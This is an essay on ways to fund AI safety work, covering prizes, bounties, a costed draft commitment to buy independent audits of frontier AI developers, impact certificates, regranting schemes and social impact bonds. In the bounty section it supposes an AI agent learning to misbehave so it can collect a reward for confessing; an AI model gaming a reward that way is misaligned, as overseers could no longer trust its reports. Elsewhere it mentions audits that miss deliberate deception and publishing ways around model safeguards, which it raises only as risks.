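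People in the AI safety field have also proposed topping up the price of interpretability tools when frontier developers use them. Defining what a tool must do to qualify is hard. A judge could hide harmful behaviours in 100 models and require the tool to find 90 of them, with few false alarms. But a firm could then build a tool that is excellent at finding planted behaviours and useless against those that arise in ordinary training.

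A $100 million prize would have the same problem on a larger scale. Supporters want a goal that is hard to achieve and easy for the public to understand, but a goal can be both without being important for safety. One sensible proposal is to first spend a few million dollars asking researchers, lawyers and economists to define possible goals and estimate what each is worth. If they couldn't agree on a goal, the donor would still have most of the $100 million.

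Bounties of $50,000–500,000 suit narrower tasks, such as building a benchmark or reproducing a paper's central claim. A donor could pay for any sound attempt to reproduce a claim, whether or not it succeeds, since a failed replication is useful too. But AI agents can now try such tasks for perhaps $1,000 an attempt, so a large bounty might attract hundreds of weak entries. Spending 24 hours checking each of 500 entries, at $150 an hour, would cost $1.8 million, more than three times the biggest bounty. A refundable deposit would discourage careless entries. A more unusual idea is to reward AI systems for reporting misbehaviour, either their own or other agents'. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, but an agent might learn to misbehave so that it can collect the reward for confessing.

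Donors could also pay frontier developers to adopt safeguards that cost them little, such as better physical security at data centres. Suppose donors offer $10 million to each of six developers, four of which would have installed the safeguard anyway. They would then spend $60 million for two additional safeguards, or $30 million each. Developers might also delay future safeguards in the hope of being paid for them. Such offers make most sense for measures that a company has already considered and rejected, and when there is evidence of what those measures would cost.

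### A draft commitment to buy independent audits

Independent audits are a stronger candidate because researchers have already written much of a specification. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one AI system. An AAL-2 audit takes months and also examines the company, using internal documents, staff interviews and closer access to its models. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are meant to detect deliberate deception, but auditors can't yet perform them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

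Perhaps a few hundred people outside the AI companies work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. A new auditing firm has to recruit and train staff before it knows whether any developer will give it access, or what it can charge. Vaccine makers face a similar problem when they have to build factories before they know whether anyone will buy the vaccine.

The draft below would address it. Developers and evaluators usually keep their contracts confidential, so the prices are assumptions.

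| Term | Draft commitment |
|---|---|
| Specification | An AAL-2 audit of a whole company, lasting about six months, with a public summary |
| Judge | An independent panel that approves auditors, assigns them to developers by lot and checks their reports |
| Volume | Two audits a year at each of six developers for five years, or 60 audits |
| Price | $5 million for each of the first 30 audits, and no more than $4 million after that |
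| Top-up | The fund pays $4 million of the price for the first 30 audits and $1 million for the rest. Developers pay the remainder |
| Failure | No top-up for a report the panel rejects, and partial repayment by auditors who leave early |

An audit by 12 people takes six staff-years. At $500,000 per staff-year, plus $500,000 for computing and secure offices, it costs $3.5 million. The early price leaves $1.5 million per audit to cover the firm's setup costs, and the later price leaves $500,000.

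The top-ups come to $120 million for the first 30 audits and $30 million for the rest. If the panel and its spot checks cost $4 million a year, the total is $170 million, which is $34 million a year or $2.8 million per audit. Twelve audits a year would require 72 full-time auditors, a large share of the people who now do this work.

The failure clause needs separate terms for auditors and developers. Suppose an auditor promises 20 audits and leaves after completing ten at the early price. It would repay $5 million, half of the extra $10 million it received over the later price, because it delivered only half the audits it promised. If a developer withdraws after an auditor has hired a team, the fund would pay the auditor $1 million. If auditors complete fewer than 12 audits in the first two years, the donors could close the fund and keep the remaining money.

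Finding a judge is also difficult. XPRIZE once changed the rules of a food contest halfway through, and many teams left. Several teams passed the published tests, but the judges awarded no grand prize. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for US government-funded research centres to help assess frontier models. These centres don't depend on money from developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The same restriction might prevent them from judging a privately funded scheme unless a government agency joined it.

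### Where the commitment could fail

Nobody can yet write a specification for a safe AI company, so the specification describes an auditor's work instead. But an auditor could spend six months at a company, interview the right people and still miss the most dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may have many internal and customised models with weaker safeguards than its main product, and that a small change in settings can make an audit out of date within days.

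The best reply is that donors would be buying information, so they should pay as much for unfavorable findings as for favorable ones. The panel could also test the auditors by planting weaknesses for them to find. An AAL-2 audit would still be unlikely to catch a company that was deliberately hiding something, and the public summary would have to include this limitation.

Developers may also look for lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues compare this risk to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditing firms competing for clients had reason to approve those clients' accounts. Assigning auditors at random and paying most of the early cost from the fund would reduce this pressure. A developer could still delay interviews or withhold documents, so each summary should list what the auditor requested and didn't receive. Auditors also earn more by finishing quickly, which gives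 them a reason to be less thorough.

There are also very few buyers, so if one of the six developers refuses, the auditors lose ten audits. If three refuse, the remaining 30 audits all get the higher top-up, and the cost rises to $4.7 million each. The companies that most need an audit may be the ones that refuse. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. If two of the six would have bought similar audits anyway, only 40 of the 60 audits are additional, and each additional audit costs $4.25 million. Insurers and large customers could make refusal more expensive by asking to see an audit before they sign a contract, but donors can't require them to.

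Finally, regulation may create demand for audits without donors paying for them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the companies that sign it to get independent evaluations. A law that made every frontier developer buy audits would achieve more than a subsidy that developers can decline, and donors might do better to spend $34 million a year on getting such a law passed.

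However, the European requirement applies only if a company can find qualified auditors, so a shortage weakens it. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed federal framework, arguing that its main requirements, including third-party audits, have "unstated prerequisites". Donors could write a clause that, once the law requires AAL-2 audits, ends the top-ups and moves the remaining money into training auditors.

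Donors could also start smaller, as Frontier does with prepurchases, by using $14 million in ordinary grants to pay the full cost of four pilot audits. They would then know what an AAL-2 audit costs, which developers cooperate and whether the auditors find anything before promising to buy 60.

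## Impact equity: rewarding those who fund early

A donor can promise to buy 60 audits because researchers have already described what an audit should contain. Nobody can write such a description for a month-old research idea, so funding one is a risk, and most donors would rather someone else went first. Manifund (2026) calls this "funder chicken", where each funder waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme that ran in 2023, called it "donor-chicken" and complained that it delays decisions.

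Donors disagree about what to fund next, so when two of them like the same project, each gains if the other pays for it. The project is delayed while each waits for the other. If they had identical priorities, they wouldn't care which of them paid.

Impact equity is meant to give donors a reason to go first. It works like this:

1. A project divides the credit for its results into shares, also called impact certificates, and sells some of them to early donors.
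2. The team uses the money to do the work.
3. A later funder judges the results and buys shares at a price that reflects their value. Paying for finished work in this way is retroactive funding.
4. Early donors who chose well get back more than they gave, and can fund new projects with it. Those who chose badly lose their money.

An impact market is a place to buy and sell these shares. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* compares it to private equity, because investors rather than foundations have to predict which projects will succeed. Most investors on Manifund can't withdraw their gains, only donate them, so picking successful projects gives them more charitable money to direct.

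### Timaeus as an investment

Manifund's main example is Timaeus, which started as a six-month project to study how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Its founders had published a research agenda and run a summit for about 140 people online and 40 in person, according to Manifund's page for the proposal. In August 2023 Manifund's regrantors gave them $143,000, including $100,000 from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had mentored one of the founders, Jesse Hoogland. The other regrantors gave only after Hubinger had recommended the project, according to Manifund's review of 2023.

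Bigger funders then supported Timaeus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) lists another $455,400 for it in the second half of 2023, and Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

If Timaeus had sold 250,000 new shares every year, its first donors, who gave $599,700 in 2023, would have paid about $2.40 a share. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which would make the 2026 price $128 a share, 53 times the 2023 price. The regrantors' shares would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme has spent so far.

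The 20% is a guess. Manifund calls it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Coefficient might have funded the other half just as generously on its own. The result also depends on how many shares later donors receive. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself every year by issuing new shares, as start-ups often do, the early donors' stake would have shrunk faster.

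| Share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Regrantors' stake if Timaeus sells the same number of shares each year | Regrantors' stake if it sells a fifth of itself each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

These figures measure how much money a later funder was willing to give, not what Timaeus discovered. That amount depends on the funder's budget as well as the organisation's work. Coefficient's AI safety commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If every grantee's income had grown at that rate, every early donor would appear to have invested very well. Dividing the 53-fold return by six to adjust for that growth leaves about nine. The same method would give an organisation a lower return if Coefficient lost interest in it, even if the quality of its work hadn't changed.

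Manifund also chose Timaeus as its example after knowing the outcome. It sent $2.01 million to 54 grants in 2023. If all the others are now worth nothing, a $7.6 million stake in Timaeus would still return almost four times the money spent on the whole portfolio, and a $3.9 million stake about twice. Those are good results for three years, but they are far below 53-fold and depend on one grant. If 1,000 donors each back a different project with a 1% chance of a huge success, about ten of them will appear to have chosen very well, whatever method they used.

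Hoogland says the early money let Timaeus start months sooner. That is better evidence of the regrantors' counterfactual impact than the notional share price.

### Trials with real money

Scott Alexander tested the full mechanism in 2023 through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He promised at least $20,000 to buy shares in successful forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, according to the blog's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. Six months later, five judges valued each project and Alexander took the median. The values totaled $21,125, and only one project had made a profit for its investors. Alexander and Manifund's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Some of that money went to founders who had kept shares.

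The biggest success was a series of workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, which drew 60 students instead of the expected ten. One investor had bought all the shares for $300 and received $7,500. The teacher had kept no shares, so he received none of this money. Alexander invited him to ask for help with his other expenses.

Investors also misjudged what the judges wanted. They put the most money, about $8,000, into subsidising prediction markets that the judges thought added little. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style website for forecasts, because its creator valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000. The judges also disagreed with each other. One valued a project in India at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander scored the trial 4 out of 10.

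Another trial in 2023 used Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI worldviews, which offered $225,000 in prizes. In Manifund's example, an author sells 20% of any winnings for $1,000, so the investor receives $5,000 if the essay wins $25,000. But only five essays received certificates, and none of the winners took part. Manifund had approached Open Philanthropy too late to become an official partner. Manifund scored the trial 2 out of 10, partly because investors came in after the authors had done the work. Their money could compensate an author who won little or nothing, but it rarely made a new essay possible.

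The next trials were larger but no more encouraging. In ACX Grants 2024, Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the rest look for investors. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of these, according to Manifund (2024). Alexander's grants had already gone to many of the obviously good projects, so investors chose from the rest. Manifund also gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. They wrote thoughtful comments, but most projects needed more money than any one volunteer had.

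The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects related to the prediction market site Manifold. The best projects had raised nothing from investors beforehand, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Manifund had still not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

In Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen says that small trials weren't worth the complication. People who can judge young projects are scarce, and an impact market needs them both to invest and to value the results. If each of the five ACX judges had spent an hour on each of the 18 projects, their time would have cost $13,500 at $150 an hour, more than 40% of what the market paid out. That cost would hardly matter if the projects were worth $1 million each. Nobody signed up when Chen proposed a conference session on the subject this year, but he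 still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and expects AI to make it cheaper to price unusual projects.

### Optimism's larger rounds

Optimism, a network for cheaper transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, has tried retroactive funding with far more money. Its first round shared $1 million among 58 projects. Its third, in early 2024, gave 501 projects 30 million Optimism tokens, then worth around $100 million. About 145 community members voted on more than 600 applicants. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken a voter over 100 hours, so most voters couldn't have looked closely at most of the projects.

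These rounds show that a committed funder can pay for finished work on a large scale. They don't test impact equity, because the money went to the projects rather than to earlier donors who held shares in them. Optimism also paid in tokens it had created, which can become more valuable when its network has useful software. An AI safety donor gets no such benefit. Tanaka's *Impact Evaluation Landscape* describes a trend towards retrospective funding, led by projects such as Optimism, but says that whether the funded projects were effective remains largely unaddressed.

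### Social impact bonds

Since 2010, governments have tested social impact bonds, which are similar to impact equity but more formal. Investors pay for a social programme, and a government repays them with a return only if the programme meets a target. A contract signed before the work begins sets the target, how it will be measured and the payment.

The first bond paid for help with housing, work and drug problems for men leaving Peterborough prison in England after sentences of under a year. Seventeen investors, mostly charitable trusts and foundations, put up about £5 million. They would be repaid if reconvictions fell by 10% in any one group of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5% across all the groups. The first group's reconvictions fell by 8.4% compared with similar prisoners elsewhere, too little to trigger a payment. Reconvictions fell by 9% across the first two groups, so the investors got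 their money back plus about 3% a year. The government had meanwhile introduced a national programme for such prisoners, and the bond never covered the third group.

New York's bond, launched in 2012, paid for behavioural therapy for teenagers held in the Rikers Island jail. Goldman Sachs agreed to lend up to $9.6 million and expected repayment if the number of days the teenagers spent back in jail fell by at least 10%. Independent evaluators found no effect, and the programme closed in 2015. The city paid nothing, as the contract intended. Goldman had lent $7.2 million by then, but a guarantee from Michael Bloomberg's charitable foundation covered $6 million, or five-sixths of the loss.

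Both contracts worked because evaluators could count reconvictions or days in jail and compare them with what happened to similar people, but the Peterborough investors' repayment still depended on which of two thresholds applied. Few outcomes in AI safety can be measured this way. A bond might repay investors in a training programme if its graduates were more likely than rejected applicants to be working in the field three years later, but it could hardly repay them for lowering the chance of catastrophe. Impact equity needs no target because results are judged later, but this leaves early donors with no contract to rely on.

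### Ordinary shares and repaid grants

Chen argues that founders could get many of the benefits of impact equity by starting a company. A small charitable fund could buy ordinary shares in it, and a large funder could later buy its services or award it a prize. Suppose the fund pays $100,000 for 5% of the company. If a later funder awards the company $10 million and the company distributes it all to shareholders, the fund receives $500,000 before tax. Company law already defines who owns what, and nobody has to set a price on credit for the impact.

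This makes sense for software or testing services that somebody will buy. It is less useful for METR, Resolution and the many other safety groups that are nonprofits, which can't sell shares.

SFF rewards early funders without any shares at all. In early 2025 about 40 people, whom it calls speculators, had budgets totalling around $20 million for making quick grants, up from $4 million when the scheme began. According to SFF, all the money comes from Jaan Tallinn. In the next funding round, other evaluators judge those early grants, and SFF adjusts each speculator's budget:

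new budget = budget left + v × B / V

Here v is the value the evaluators assign to the speculator's grant, V is the total value of all the early grants they judged, and B is the amount Tallinn decides to put back into the scheme.

Suppose Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. Her budget then grows by three times the value the evaluators assign to the grant. If they value it at $33,000, she gets back $99,000 and her new budget is $249,000. If they value it at $5,000, she gets back $15,000 and her new budget is $165,000. Alice never owns any of this money, and SFF's promises are not binding.

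SFF subtracts the early grant from what the organisation receives in the round, so it doesn't pay for the same work twice. If the early grant was larger than the later recommendation, the organisation keeps the difference. These differences totalled $0.59 million in 2025, according to SFF (2025), a modest cost for faster decisions. A drawback is that only applicants with an early grant are guaranteed consideration in the 2026 round, in which SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million. Evaluators can add other applicants, but people whom no speculator knows are at a disadvantage.

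Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened this year, uses a simpler rule. If an early donor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back to the donor (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). The project still gets $50,000 in total but receives part of it sooner. For the first round, Habryka expected funders to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due in October, but planned only limited use of early grants.

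Repayment lets a small fund use the same money repeatedly. If later funders repay a share r of its grants, a fund with a budget of b can eventually make grants worth

b / (1 − r)

A $1 million fund that recovers 80% of its grants each time can make $5 million in grants in total. It also has a reason to back projects that bigger donors are likely to support, instead of leaving those projects to them. But it gives up the chance of a very large return. Under Lightcone's basic rule, Timaeus' regrantors would have recovered their $143,000 from the autumn 2023 grants, not $7.6 million three years later.

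A reward of $143,000 is probably enough to end funder chicken. A larger reward makes sense if it identifies people who are unusually good at finding neglected projects, and SFF's formula offers a limited version of this. But the speculators who best predict the evaluators' opinions will gain the most. If the evaluators overlook an important kind of research, a speculator who funds it will end up with a smaller budget.

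### Projects whose harms no investor bears

A shareholder can't lose more than the price of the shares. This can make a harmful project look like a good investment. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $5 million worth of good, a 10% chance of doing $10 million worth of harm, and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. On average it does $500,000 of harm, before counting its cost:

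0.1 × $5 million − 0.1 × $10 million = −$500,000

But its shares would be worth $500,000 to investors on average if a later funder paid in full for success, because investors pay nothing for the harm. They would expect a profit of $400,000.

A commenter on SFF's announcement of its early grants raised the same problem with the example of a grant that would probably do more harm than good but had a small chance of turning out better than all the others. In AI safety, such a project might publish a way around a model's safeguards in the hope that developers would fix the weakness before criminals used it.

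Keeping all profits in charitable accounts makes reckless investment less tempting, since few donors want to pay for something they believe is harmful, but it doesn't protect against honest mistakes. If 20 donors consider a risky project and 19 think it dangerous, the twentieth can still fund it, because Lightcone Commons gives nobody the power to block another donor's grant.

The later funder is best placed to reduce this risk. It can announce that it will judge projects by the risks that were foreseeable at the start, so that investors earn nothing from a dangerous project that turned out well by luck. It can also require advance approval for work on dangerous capabilities and refuse to buy shares in any project that went ahead without it. These rules bring back some of the investigation that impact equity was supposed to replace, but only for the projects that need it most.

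### Whether later funders will pay

Manifund has found the later funder the hardest participant to recruit. Most donors want their money to make something happen, and by the time they buy impact shares it has already happened. Two effects could make the purchase worthwhile. The early donors can spend the money on new projects, and other people may fund early because they have seen somebody get repaid. Let m be the good that early donors do with a returned dollar, compared with the good the later funder would do with it, and let a be the extra good from encouraging others. Buying the shares is better than making another grant if

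m + a > 1

If the early donors are twice as good at choosing projects, m is 2 and the funder should certainly give them money. But it could do so through a regranting budget, with no shares or valuations. The added complexity of impact equity is justified only if it encourages others or reveals good early donors whom the funder would not have found.

Impact equity encourages early funding only if investors trust that someone will later buy their shares. Suppose a $50,000 project has a 10% chance of producing shares worth $1 million. If payment is certain, the shares are worth $100,000 on average, but an investor who sees less than an even chance of finding a buyer after a success would expect to lose money. Once a project has succeeded, a funder can save money by not paying, and a holder of impact shares usually has only a statement of interest. A vaccine maker could rely on a legal contract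 with the World Bank.

The 2024 ACX market shows how weak such statements can be. Manifund (2024) named five future buyers that together gave away $5–33 million a year. They agreed to consider successful projects but didn't set aside a fixed sum, and it is unclear how much they paid. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, has announced that it is closing and transferring its remaining balance to a new fund. Chen says Manifund has never arranged retroactive funding on a very large scale.

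A commenter on Chen's essay added that much of the work such a market rewards would have happened anyway. For example, the creator of The Base Rate Times built it without an investor. A later funder could save money by repaying only donors who gave before a project had any other support, but it would still reward some friends of founders for backing projects that would have gone ahead without them.

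Coefficient could test the idea without creating a market. It could promise that, whenever it first funds an organisation, it will also repay small donors who supported that organisation in the previous two years, up to $250,000 per organisation. The money would go into accounts for new charitable grants. If 50 organisations qualified each year and the average repayment per organisation was $100,000, this would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.5% of Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2026. Coefficient could offer repayment in randomly chosen research areas and see whether new projects there found their first donor sooner than projects in other areas.
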